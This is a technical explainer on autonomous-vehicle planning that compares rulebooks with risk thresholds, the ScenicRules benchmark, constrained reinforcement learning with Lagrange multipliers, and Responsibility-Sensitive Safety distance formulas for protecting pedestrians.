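Most finished drives hit nobody, so they tie on the top rule and can be compared on the lower ones. But a planner choosing what to do next has to compare collision probabilities, which are almost never exactly equal. If one plan has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a pedestrian and another has a 0.99-in-a-million chance but takes three hours longer, strict priority selects the slower plan. Staying parked would rank above both. The rules on progress and comfort therefore almost never affect the choice.

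The same thing happens when somebody ranks planners first by their total collisions in a long test. A planner with three pedestrian collisions beats one with four, even if it does much worse on everything else. Yet a difference of one collision could easily be luck.

Wongpiromsarn's answer is to give each rule a threshold. If $\rho$ is the risk of violating a rule and $\gamma$ is the largest acceptable risk, the rulebook compares only the excess:

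$$r_{\text{risk}} = \max(\rho - \gamma,\, 0).$$

All plans below the threshold tie at zero, so the next rule can decide between them. A threshold can also select the balanced planner from the discussion of weights, which no weighted sum could pick. The bold, balanced and cautious planners had 10, 6 and 2 pedestrian collisions, so strict priority for pedestrians picks the cautious one. With a threshold of seven collisions, the balanced and cautious planners tie on the first rule, and the balanced one wins because it completes more trips on time.

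Ignoring small differences in risk can produce circular preferences. Suppose that three plans have risks of 0, 1.5 and 3, that faster plans are riskier, and that differences below 2 don't count. The second plan beats the first because it is faster, and the third beats the second for the same reason. But the first beats the third because the difference in their risks is too large to ignore. Wongpiromsarn proves that fixed thresholds never produce such a circle.

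#### Choosing the threshold

Somebody still has to choose $\gamma$ and how to summarise the risk. Wongpiromsarn shows how much depends on this with the example of a car that is 25 metres from a group of pedestrians on the pavement and approaching them at 15 m/s. The top rule is to avoid hitting pedestrians, with violations measured by the square of the impact speed. The second is to stay in the lane. Below these are two incomparable rules, to keep traffic flowing and to keep passengers comfortable. The probabilities in the example are illustrative.

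| Plan | Chance of hitting a pedestrian | Squared speed at impact | Other rules violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed and lane | 0.1% | 225 | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | Traffic flow |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | – | Traffic flow, comfort |
| Keep speed, move over by 1 metre | 0 | – | Lane keeping |

Slowing down gently makes a collision more likely because some pedestrians take it as a sign that the car is letting them cross.

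If the top rule allows a 0.1% chance of a collision, the car keeps its speed and lane, since that plan violates no other rule. If the top rule is stricter, only stopping and moving over remain, and moving over is chosen only if the lane-keeping rule allows a deviation of a metre. If the top rule limits only the worst possible outcome and allows a squared impact speed of 200, slowing down gently can be chosen because its impact is slightly slower, even though it is ten times as likely to hit somebody as keeping speed.

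Choosing a threshold therefore requires some of the same judgement as choosing weights. Below the threshold, the planner may accept more risk to pedestrians for even the smallest gain on a lower-ranked rule. The threshold also applies to each plan separately, so a car that passed a thousand such groups at a 0.1% risk each would hit about one person while satisfying its top rule every time. But a threshold is easier to debate than a weight because it is an explicit limit on acceptable risk.

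A planner can apply such a rulebook one rank at a time. A follow-up paper, *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), describes an algorithm that starts with the top rule and keeps every plan within that rule's threshold, or the plans with the lowest risk if there are none. It then applies the next rule to the plans that remain. Finding these sets exactly can take too long, so the algorithm approximates them and calculates a limit on how far its answer may be from the best. Wongpiromsarn tested it on a simulated motorway merge. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) uses the ranking to determine which rules a controller relaxes first.

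### ScenicRules

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark around a rulebook of 19 rules, each with a formal definition and a measure of how badly a drive violates it. Five of the rules concern vulnerable road users, meaning people such as pedestrians and cyclists who have no vehicle to protect them. The rule against hitting them is in the top group and is separate from the rule against hitting vehicles. Its measure is the kinetic energy the ego vehicle loses plus the energy the person gains, summed over everyone the vehicle hits.

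There are more than $10^{35}$ ways to order 19 rules, so Chang and colleagues sort them into seven groups and rank the groups.

| Group, in the default order | Purpose of its rules |
|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Prevent direct harm to road users |
| Road compliance | Keep the car where the road layout allows it |
| Safety-enhancing | Make traffic safer and smoother when no harm is imminent |
| Social interpretability | Make the car predictable to others |
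| Precautionary | Reduce risks that may develop later |
| Progress and passenger comfort (two groups) | Reach the destination smoothly |

Every rule in a higher group takes priority over every rule in a lower one. Within a group, the rules may rank equally, or those about vulnerable road users may come first. Seven groups can be strictly ordered in 5,040 ways, which is still a lot, but people can discuss whether road compliance should outrank predictability more easily than they can debate how to rank 19 separate rules.

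#### Agreement with people

Chang and colleagues used the dataset from *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) to check whether the ranking matches human judgement. The dataset contains 92 simulated traffic scenarios, with several possible drives through each. Sixty-five annotators, all with at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, watched videos of two drives through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable one. They judged 1,682 pairs, many of them difficult. More than 90% of the annotators agreed on 763 pairs, but in 326 the majority was 70% or less.

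Helou and colleagues turned these choices into a score for each drive and counted how often a method preferred the drive with the higher score. Guessing would be right half the time. They had also designed a rulebook without looking at the data. It left 118 pairs unranked, mostly because it treated clearance on the left and clearance on the right as incomparable, and it preferred the higher-scoring drive in 78.9% of the other pairs. For the comparison below, a small decision tree trained on the data ranked the 118 remaining pairs.

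| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees learned from the data) | 82.3% ± 2.4 |
| ScenicRules with tuned parameters, such as minimum distances | 81.8% ± 2.0 |
| ScenicRules | 80.9% ± 1.8 |
| Logistic regression (learned weights) | 79.1% ± 2.5 |
| Helou and colleagues' rulebook with a decision tree | 78.4% ± 2.8 |

The differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The ScenicRules rulebook did about as well as the models trained on the dataset, without being fitted to it. It was also close to the typical annotator, who agreed with 84.1% of the combined preferences. A ranking therefore seems to lose little accuracy compared with learned weights, and it shows which rule decided each case.

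This is weaker evidence about pedestrians. Collisions were much rarer in the dataset than driving too close to vehicles or leaving the lane, so most of the agreement probably comes from cases about clearance and lane position. The videos also did not always show clearly whether the car had hit something, and the dataset had no bicycles. Chang and colleagues left out the rules on progress and comfort because of limitations in the data. They argue that adding these rules at the bottom of the ranking would not have reduced the agreement, which is plausible, but without them the test provides little evidence about whether people want safety to have strict priority over progress.

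#### Definitions

A rulebook includes the definitions of its rules as well as their ranking. Chang and colleagues kept the ranking fixed and tried three changes to the definitions.

| Change | Agreement | Preferences changed | Deciding rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.97% | – | – |
| Add up all moments of driving too close to a vehicle, instead of taking the worst | 80.92% | 6 | 1 |
| Classify other vehicles as in front, left or right by the car's heading instead of its future path | 81.63% | 23 | 251 |
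| Check only whether the car's centre is on the correct side of the road, instead of the whole car | 78.95% | 69 | 171 |

The last change reduced agreement by two points, more than the gap between the untuned rulebook and the random forest. The heading change altered few preferences but often changed the rule that decided them. A company that uses the rulebook to explain its car's choices could therefore get different explanations from two versions that produce the same choice.

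A rule about pedestrians would similarly have to define how close is too close, and whether to measure only the closest pass or add up several. If a regulator set the order of the rules but left these definitions to manufacturers, the manufacturers would still partly decide how driving is judged.

#### Order by context

People also want rules ranked differently in different situations. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The default ranking favoured moving away from them, for example by changing lanes, because keeping a safe distance is a safety-enhancing rule and ranks above being predictable. Most annotators wanted the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the pedestrians having caused the close approach, and suggest separating violations that the car causes from those that others cause.

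That seems reasonable for distance, where a violation usually causes discomfort or a small risk. It would be more worrying for collisions, since a car can often avoid hitting somebody who made a mistake. NAVSIM's at-fault filter already ignores some collisions with pedestrians.

Agreement rose to 86.0% when Chang and colleagues chose the best order for each scenario, always with the safety-critical group first. It was 85.1% when they swapped only neighbouring groups. This supports the view that the right order depends on context, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The other four groups can be ordered in 24 ways, a scenario has about 18 pairs on average, and Chang and colleagues describe no separate data for testing the orders they chose. Some of the gain may come from fitting the quirks of a few annotators.

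A moving car would also have to recognise its situation before it could pick the right order of rules. Some situations are easy to recognise, such as that of an ambulance on duty, which may rank progress above staying on the correct side of the road, or a car with weak brakes, which may put more emphasis on keeping its distance. Others depend on guesses about people. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, point out that an adult beside a crossing may wait for the car to pass, while a child may step out anywhere, believing that the car has to stop. They criticise Censi and colleagues for not explaining how to select a rulebook for a situation, or whether one rulebook can fit many situations. A later situation-aware version addresses this, but in their view it still depends on assumptions about the right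 order, which developers should write down during design.

#### The error value

A benchmark usually needs a number for each drive, and ScenicRules provides one called the error value. Each violated rule adds

$$2^{m},$$

where $m$ is the number of rules with lower priority. The paper's example has four rules. "No collision" is at the top with three rules below it, so its weight is $2^3 = 8$. The second rule has a weight of $2^2 = 4$. The two at the bottom, one of which is "right clearance", have a weight of $2^0 = 1$ each. A drive that violates "no collision" and "right clearance" has an error value of $8 + 1 = 9$.

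This is a weighted sum, but for a single drive it preserves the ranking. Violating all three lower rules adds at most 6, so it is still better than violating "no collision" alone. The same holds for any number of rules because the weights below a rule with weight $2^m$ never add up to more than $2^m - 1$. This works only because each rule counts at most once per drive.

Because each rule counts only once, brushing a cyclist at walking pace gets the same error value as killing one at 50 km/h, and hitting three people gets the same as hitting one. The measure for the pedestrian rule reflects these differences, but the error value does not.

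Averaging over drives removes the guarantee. Suppose that two planners complete ten drives each under the four-rule example.

| Planner | Violations | Average error value |
|---|---|---|
| A | A collision in one drive, nothing in the other nine | 0.8 |
| B | Passing too close on the right in nine drives, nothing in the tenth | 0.9 |

Planner A has the lower average and ranks first, although the rulebook puts its violation above anything that planner B did.

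Adding more rules mainly makes it harder for violations of the lowest ones to offset a violation of the top one. If all 19 rules had their own rank, the top rule would have a weight of 262,144, so it would take that many violations of the lowest rule to offset hitting a pedestrian. In NAVSIM, six more comfortable scenes are enough. But under the same ranking of 19 rules, two violations of the second rule or four of the third would also offset hitting a pedestrian.

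#### Tests of two driving agents

Chang and colleagues tested two agents in the MetaDrive simulator, a rule-based one that follows a given path and one trained by reinforcement learning. They used 200 common traffic scenarios, half with a pedestrian, and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports from California. For each scenario, a search program varied details such as speeds and distances over 30 runs to find violations, so the results don't estimate how often the agents would fail in ordinary driving. The published error values range from 0 (no violations) to 1 (every rule violated).

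| Scenarios | Agent | Average error value | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | Rule-based | 0.127 | 76.6% |
| Common, vehicles only | Trained | 0.134 | 96.9% |
| Common, with vulnerable road users | Rule-based | 0.124 | 86.4% |
| Common, with vulnerable road users | Trained | 0.161 | 97.7% |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Rule-based | 0.470 | 99.3% |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | Trained | 0.252 | 96.5% |
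| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | Rule-based | 0.265 | 98.0% |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | Trained | 0.105 | 92.7% |

The benchmark is good at finding failures. In the common scenarios with pedestrians, it found 291 different combinations of broken rules for the rule-based agent and 350 for the trained one. But a run counts as a failure even if it breaks only a minor rule, so the trained agent's 97.7% failure rate doesn't mean that it nearly always drove dangerously.

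The results give little information about pedestrian collisions. The trained agent violated every rule at least once in the scenarios with vulnerable road users, so it must have hit at least one, but the published results don't count these collisions separately. The average error values don't show how many there were either. Both agents had lower averages in near-accidents with vulnerable road users than in those without, which could mean that they hit few people or that the scenarios differed. The averages are probably also on different scales, because the published percentages suggest that 19 rules applied when vulnerable road users were present and only 14 when they weren't.

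To keep the rules ranked over a whole test, an evaluator would have to total each rule's violations separately and compare planners on the top rule first. That comparison would also need a threshold, or one unlucky run could decide it.

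## Can each harm have its own limit during training?

Reinforcement learning can set a separate limit on each kind of harm, so that more progress can't make up for hitting too many pedestrians. In two driving experiments from 2026, the best planners trained this way had fewer collisions than planners trained on a single reward, but they made less progress or took longer, and they still exceeded some of their limits. Neither experiment counted pedestrian collisions separately.

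### The constrained problem

Reinforcement learning usually models driving as a Markov decision process, in which the planner observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward at each step. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for each kind of violation, such as 1 for hitting a pedestrian, and a ceiling on each cost. If $\pi$ is the planner's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, the problem is

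$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k \ \text{ for every } k,$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward, $J_{C_k}$ is the expected total cost of violation $k$, and $d_k$ is its ceiling. A policy that exceeds any ceiling is ruled out, whatever its reward.

This protects pedestrians only if they have their own ceiling. Suppose that a developer allows 10 collisions of all kinds per million kilometres.

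| Policy | Vehicle collisions | Pedestrian collisions | Total ceiling of 10 | Pedestrian ceiling of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | Passes | Passes |
| B | 4 | 6 | Passes | Fails |

If B makes slightly more progress, training under the total ceiling leads to B even though it hits six times as many pedestrians, whereas the pedestrian ceiling rules B out.

Some constrained planners put several harms under one limit. *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) limits the combined total for collisions, risky behaviour and unexpected decisions. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) limit a weighted sum of the average risk to road users, the inequality of that risk and the worst possible harm. They treat all road users equally, but note that a designer could give pedestrians and cyclists more weight. In both papers, as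 in a weighted score, a decrease in one term can offset an increase in another.

*World Models as Adversaries* (2026) sets a threshold for each type of violation. It trains a planner against simulated attackers, and without these thresholds the planner could learn to escape the attackers by driving off the road.

### How training finds the exchange rate

A common way to solve the constrained problem is the Lagrangian method, which moves the ceilings into the objective:

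$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k\,\bigl(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\bigr)$$

Each $\lambda_k$ is a multiplier that sets how much reward the planner loses for each extra unit of cost $k$. Training adjusts it by repeating three steps.

1. Run the current policy in simulation and estimate each cost.
2. Replace each multiplier with $\max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_k + \alpha(J_{C_k} - d_k)\bigr)$, where $\alpha$ is a step size. The multiplier rises if the cost is above its ceiling and falls if it is below, but never goes below zero.
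3. Adjust the policy to increase $\mathcal{L}$ under the new multipliers.

The three updates below use invented collision rates per million kilometres. The ceilings are 1 for pedestrians and 9 for vehicles, the step size is 0.5, and both multipliers start at 2.

| Update | Pedestrian rate | New pedestrian multiplier | Vehicle rate | New vehicle multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 + 0.5(6 − 1) = 4.5 | 4 | 2 + 0.5(4 − 9) = −0.5, so 0 |
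| 2 | 3 | 4.5 + 0.5(3 − 1) = 5.5 | 11 | 0 + 0.5(11 − 9) = 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 5.5 + 0.5(0 − 1) = 5 | 9 | 1 + 0.5(9 − 9) = 1 |

The first policy is B from the example above. After the first update, vehicle collisions carry no penalty, so the planner has more of them and exceeds the vehicle ceiling. By the third update, one pedestrian collision is penalized as heavily as five vehicle collisions, a ratio that nobody chose in advance.

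At any moment, the planner is still training on a weighted reward. But if it finds a way to gain progress by hitting more people, the pedestrian multiplier keeps rising until the penalty outweighs the gain. The developer chooses the ceiling but doesn't have to guess the weight needed to meet it. The lane-keeping system in *CRLLK* (2025) uses separate thresholds for lane keeping and collisions because finding good weights by hand takes extensive searches.

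Much of this work builds on *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots rather than cars. In one task, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a fixed penalty of 1 for leaving the area, it committed massive violations. With a penalty of 5, it avoided violations but never learned to earn any reward. A designer could easily miss the useful range between those two values.

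Their algorithm calculates new multipliers from scratch at every update instead of nudging the old ones. It kept the robots close to the limit throughout training, but each experiment had only one limit. They also proved that after an update the cost can exceed its ceiling $d$ by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ limits how far the policy can change in one update, $\gamma$ is the discount on later costs, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's actions cause in any state. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this comes to about 1,400 times $\epsilon$. The proof therefore promises much less than the robots achieved.

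### Results in driving simulators

#### Three ceilings in NAVSIM

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) took a planner that had learned by imitation on NAVSIM's training scenes and trained it by reinforcement learning on about 11,000 further scenes. The reward covered progress, comfort and the other terms that EPDMS averages. At-fault collisions, leaving the road and driving in the wrong direction each had its own limit of 1%.

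For comparison, they trained the same planner with EPDMS as its reward, with weighted sums, and with an older constrained method called PPO-Lagrangian. The table shows results on the 450 real scenes of navhard. The violation rates are 100% minus the published subscores, so they are approximate where a violation scores one half.

| Training | At-fault collisions | Leaving the road | Wrong direction | Progress | EPDMS |
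|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7% | 21.1% | 2.2% | 83.6 | 65.1 |
| EPDMS as the reward | 10.3% | 20.0% | 5.3% | 94.4 | 61.2 |
| Weighted sum with tuned weights | 6.8% | 23.5% | 2.9% | 89.0 | 62.3 |
| Ceilings, PPO-Lagrangian | 1.4% | 10.9% | 0.6% | 72.1 | 73.7 |
| Ceilings, Constrained GRPO | 4.3% | 7.2% | 1.1% | 79.6 | 77.4 |

Girgis and colleagues propose a method called Constrained GRPO. Compared with imitation alone, it reduced the number of scenes in which the car left the road from about 95 to 32, but lost four points of progress. The number of scenes with at-fault collisions fell only from about 21 to 19, which was still more than four times the ceiling. On navhard's synthetic scenes, its collision rate was 14.7%. The ceilings applied to the training scenes, and training under them did not ensure that the planner would meet them on harder ones.

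The two planners without ceilings got further and had more collisions. Using EPDMS as the reward more than doubled the collision rate and lowered the final EPDMS. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the gates, which reduce the reward to zero after any violation, leaving the planner little to learn from.

Even after training with ceilings, choosing a planner by EPDMS can mean choosing the one with more collisions. PPO-Lagrangian had a third as many at-fault collisions as Constrained GRPO, but its EPDMS on these scenes was lower because it made less progress and left the road more often. All at-fault collisions share one ceiling, so the results don't show how many pedestrians either planner hit.

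#### Three road users at one junction

*BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives individual road users their own costs, limits and multipliers. In the CARLA simulator, the car had to cross a junction while a cyclist ran a red light, one vehicle followed a metre behind and another drove alongside. Braking for the cyclist made a rear-end collision more likely, so the training signals for the two limits could cancel each other out.

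Their planner, BAP-SRL, scales each multiplier by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor is larger when the danger from that road user is more urgent or its limit has been hard to meet. The cyclist starts with the highest priority. PPO, the unconstrained baseline in this table, is a standard reinforcement learning method.

| Planner | Drives with a collision | Average speed | Time to destination |
|---|---|---|---|
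| PPO | 44% | 14.2 km/h | 14.7 s |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23% | 11.2 km/h | 17.9 s |
| BAP-SRL | 9% | 13.3 km/h | 16.9 s |

BAP-SRL had about a fifth as many collisions as PPO and was 7% slower on average. Its lead over PPO-Lagrangian in 100 test drives is probably not due to chance, but the test covers only one junction. It also had the jerkiest ride of the planners tested.

Other constrained methods did much worse. Achiam and colleagues' algorithm collided in 34% of drives, and GradS, a variant of PPO-Lagrangian, collided in 46%. TRPO, which had no constraints, collided in 30.5%.

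BAP-SRL also missed its own limits by a wide margin. Each collision added 50 to a cost limited to 0.1 per drive, so the limit allowed one collision in 500 drives with each of the three other road users, none of which was a pedestrian. Training limited these collisions separately, but Lian and colleagues report only the combined collision rate, which doesn't show whether BAP-SRL hit the cyclist less often or mainly avoided the other vehicles.

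### Multipliers that react too late

Achiam and colleagues found that ordinary multiplier updates often corrected too much or too little. In the circle task, the multiplier was low while the robot could barely move. Around the 350th update, the robot learned to run and broke the limit before the multiplier had risen enough to prevent it. In simpler tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could greatly reduce the reward.

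Some multipliers never settle on a value. Suppose the bold, balanced and cautious planners from the discussion of weights must stay below a limit of seven pedestrian collisions. Of the planners that comply, the balanced one completes the most trips. But when the multiplier is below 5 points per collision, training favours the bold planner, whose 10 collisions push the multiplier up. Once it rises above 5, training favours the cautious planner, whose 2 collisions bring it back down. Training could switch between these two indefinitely without ever settling on the balanced planner.

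A policy that chooses randomly between the two could meet the limit exactly by driving boldly on five trips in eight and cautiously on the rest.

A multiplier can also rise without having the intended effect. Girgis and colleagues modified GRPO, a method that generates 16 paths for a scene, compares each with the group's average and divides the difference by the group's spread. If training combines the reward and harm signals before this division, raising one multiplier also changes the influence of all the others. In that version, the multiplier for leaving the road came close to its maximum, but the planner still missed the target and progress kept rising. Constrained GRPO standardises each signal separately before combining them, and its planner responded within about 1,000 training steps.

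### Rare collisions

Rare collisions make multipliers unstable, just as they make training with very large weights unstable. Suppose a policy is exactly at a ceiling of one pedestrian collision per million kilometres, each batch covers 100,000 kilometres and the step size is again 0.5. About nine batches in ten have no collision, and each of them lowers the multiplier by 0.5. A batch with one collision gives an estimated rate of 10 per million kilometres and raises the multiplier by 4.5. The penalty swings up and down although the policy's true rate hasn't changed. A smaller step size reduces the swings, but the multiplier then rises more slowly when driving gets worse.

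Li and Okhrin saw the same pattern in training, where risk costs were usually close to zero with occasional spikes. They trained the planner more often on the moments whose reward or cost it had predicted worst. Achiam and colleagues added the predicted chance of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost, and Lian and colleagues added a cost for coming close to a collision. These added costs give the planner a signal before anybody is hit, but it must then also satisfy a limit on predicted danger, which may not match the number of people hurt.

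### Ceilings that conflict

A set of limits may be impossible to satisfy together. A car travelling at speed $v$ when a pedestrian appears at distance $d$ must decelerate by at least $v^2/(2d)$ to stop in time. At 10 m/s and 8 metres, that is 6.25 m/s². A comfort limit of 4 m/s² would make a collision unavoidable unless the car can steer round the pedestrian.

*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, 2026) tested this conflict on a simulated track where a pedestrian may suddenly appear on a crossing. The planner imitated a noisy rule-based driver that hit the pedestrian in 18% of tests.

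| Limits during training | Pedestrian collision rate |
|---|---|
| Acceleration only | 31% |
| Acceleration and pedestrian safety, equally important | 14% |
| Pedestrian safety first, then acceleration | 0% |

With only the acceleration limit, the planner couldn't brake hard enough and did worse than the driver it imitated. With equal limits, it reached a compromise that violated both. The third version gradually reduced the penalty for violating the acceleration limit during training and kept the penalty for violating the pedestrian limit constant. In the mathematical version of the problem, this method satisfies the pedestrian limit first, if possible, and then violates the acceleration limit as little as it can.

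This ranks two rules, as in a rulebook, so even with separate ceilings, someone still has to decide which harm matters more. The zero comes from a test with one pedestrian on one simple track, which Andrews and colleagues call a toy experiment. But it is the only result here that measures pedestrian collisions separately under their own limit.

A multiplier that keeps growing can also be a sign that its ceiling is impossible to meet, because the violation never ends. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) treats a state as unsafe once its multiplier passes a set threshold. Another sign is a car that hardly moves, since a parked car has no at-fault collisions. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one baseline in CARLA survived for thousands of steps at close to zero speed. A developer can require a minimum amount of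 progress, but that minimum may conflict with the safety ceilings.

### Costs as proxies

A ceiling limits only what is measured, which can differ from the harm itself. Lian and colleagues measure the danger of an approaching collision as its probability multiplied by the change in the ego vehicle's own speed, which depends on the other road user's mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits another car of the same mass at a relative speed of 10 m/s, its speed changes by 5 m/s. If it hits a cyclist and bicycle with a combined mass of 90 kg at the same relative speed, its speed changes by only 0.57 m/s, while the cyclist's changes by 9.4 m/s. At the same probability, the collision with the cyclist therefore counts about a ninth as much as the collision with the car.

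They also have a cost for actual collisions, which counts every collision equally, and they give the cyclist a higher priority. But neither the collision cost nor the priority corrects the measure of danger. Li and Okhrin avoid this problem by estimating the harm to each party separately.

A planner trained with a ceiling on a harm can also learn to cause that harm at close to the permitted rate. In a small grid world, Girgis and colleagues allowed a simulated agent to step on lava at a rate of up to 1%. Under their method the rate rose towards that limit, because the multiplier falls when the rate is below the ceiling and the agent can then take more risks to reach its goal. They consider this good behaviour, since the agent reaches its goal more often. The ceiling for pedestrian collisions should therefore be the lowest rate that the developer can justify.

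### Average and tail limits

A ceiling on the average rate also permits concentrated risk. If a car hits 100 pedestrians per million kilometres near schools and none elsewhere, and 1% of its driving is near schools, its overall rate is 1 per million kilometres. The developer could set a separate ceiling for school streets, but would have to anticipate the need for one.

A stricter option is to set a limit for every state the car can be in. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this would in theory take infinitely many multipliers. Feasible Actor Critic, a method described in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), replaces the single multiplier $\lambda$ with a function $\lambda(s)$ of the state $s$. The penalty for risk can then be high near a school and low on an empty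 road.

A tail limit restricts the average cost of the worst drives, such as the worst 1%. This average is the conditional value at risk. A probability limit instead restricts how often the cost exceeds some level $c$:

$$P(C > c) \le p$$

Suppose that two planners complete 1,000 drives each, and that the cost measures how badly people are hurt.

| Planner | Harmful drives | Harm in each | Average | Average of the worst 1% | Chance of any harm |
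|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent minor injuries | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
| One disaster | 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1% |

Both planners meet a limit of 0.1 on the average. The planner with the disaster fails a limit of 5 on the worst 1%, and the planner with frequent minor injuries fails a limit of 1% on the chance of any harm. A developer who wanted to prevent both kinds of harm would need the last two limits.

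If a cost is 1 after a violation and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of a violation, so Girgis and colleagues' 1% ceilings are already probability limits. When violations are rare, a tail limit on such a cost adds nothing to a probability limit. For example, if 0.1% of drives include a collision, the worst 1% of drives average 0.1 collisions, which is just the overall average of 0.001 multiplied by 100. A tail limit becomes useful when the cost measures severity, or when the developer applies the limit to places instead of drives. In the school example, the worst 1% of the driving has a rate of 100 collisions per million kilometres, so a tail limit of 5 would reject the planner even if nobody had thought about schools.

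Achiam and colleagues cite a 2015 method by Chow and colleagues that learns multipliers for limits on this kind of tail risk. Tail limits worsen the shortage of data, though, because the worst 1% of 1,000 drives is only ten.

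## Can a hard limit on the moving car prevent the harm?

A hard limit can prevent a collision if the car detects the pedestrian correctly and still has room to stop. The car checks each planned action against the limit and replaces any that would break it. For example, if the planned action is to keep the same speed while approaching an occupied crossing, the check can make the car brake instead.

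A hard limit on the moving car applies during the drive, to one pedestrian at one moment, so careful driving elsewhere can't make up for breaking it. A score is calculated only after the drive. A limit on collisions during training changes how a planner tends to drive, but nothing enforces that limit once the car is on the road.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of such limits called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas for five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

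The first rule requires a minimum following distance. In the worst case, the car in front brakes hard while the car behind is still reacting, and perhaps speeding up. The car behind must therefore leave a gap of at least

$$d_{\min} = v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,a_{\text{max,brake}}}$$

or zero, if the result is negative. The symbols are:

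- $v_r$ and $v_f$, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- $\rho$, the rear car's response time
- $a_{\text{accel}}$, the most that the rear car may accelerate during that time
- $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, the least that it will brake afterwards
- $a_{\text{max,brake}}$, the most that the front car is expected to brake

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, then brakes at 5 m/s². The front car brakes at up to 8 m/s².

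1. While responding, the rear car covers $15(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2)(0.5)^2 = 7.75$ metres and reaches 16 m/s.
2. Braking from that speed takes another $16^2/10 = 25.6$ metres.
3. The front car needs $15^2/16 = 14.1$ metres to stop.
4. The minimum gap is $7.75 + 25.6 - 14.1 = 19.3$ metres.

If the gap falls below this distance, the rear car may not accelerate by more than the limit during the response time, and must then brake at 5 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again. If it has already stopped, it must not set off. When several road users are nearby, RSS calculates the highest acceleration its rules allow for each one and applies the lowest of these, so plenty of room around one pedestrian can't offset too little around another.

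Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than expected. The rear car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the required response either restores a safe gap or stops the car in time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining control decisions with continuous motion, to confirm the result for motion along the road.

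A proof is attractive because testing can't easily establish a very low rate of harm. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take about 30 billion miles of test driving, which would have to be repeated whenever the planning software changed. A proof about the check would still hold after such a change because it doesn't depend on which planner is used.

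But the proof depends on its assumptions. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a rear car that kept exactly 19.3 metres away and responded as slowly as the rule allows would hit it at about 5 m/s. Assuming harder braking makes the rule safer but lengthens the gap. If the rule assumed the front car's braking was unlimited, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary and stay 33 metres back, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set these values.

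### A pedestrian behind a parked vehicle

The same formula gives the speed at which a car can stop for a pedestrian. For someone who steps out and stands still, $v_f = 0$ and the last term disappears. If the car isn't accelerating, it needs $v\rho + v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop, where $v$ is its speed and $b$ its braking. The highest speed at which it can stop within $d$ metres is then

$$v_{\max} = b\left(\sqrt{\rho^2 + \frac{2d}{b}} - \rho\right).$$

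Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle when the car is 10 metres away. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 7 m/s², the highest speed from which the car can stop within that distance is $7(\sqrt{0.25 + 20/7} - 0.5) = 8.8$ m/s, or 32 km/h.

| Distance | Response time | Braking | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 32 km/h |
| 10 m | 1.0 s | 7 m/s² | 24 km/h |
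| 10 m | 0.5 s | 5 m/s² | 28 km/h |
| 10 m | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² (slippery road) | 23 km/h |
| 5 m | 0.5 s | 7 m/s² | 20 km/h |
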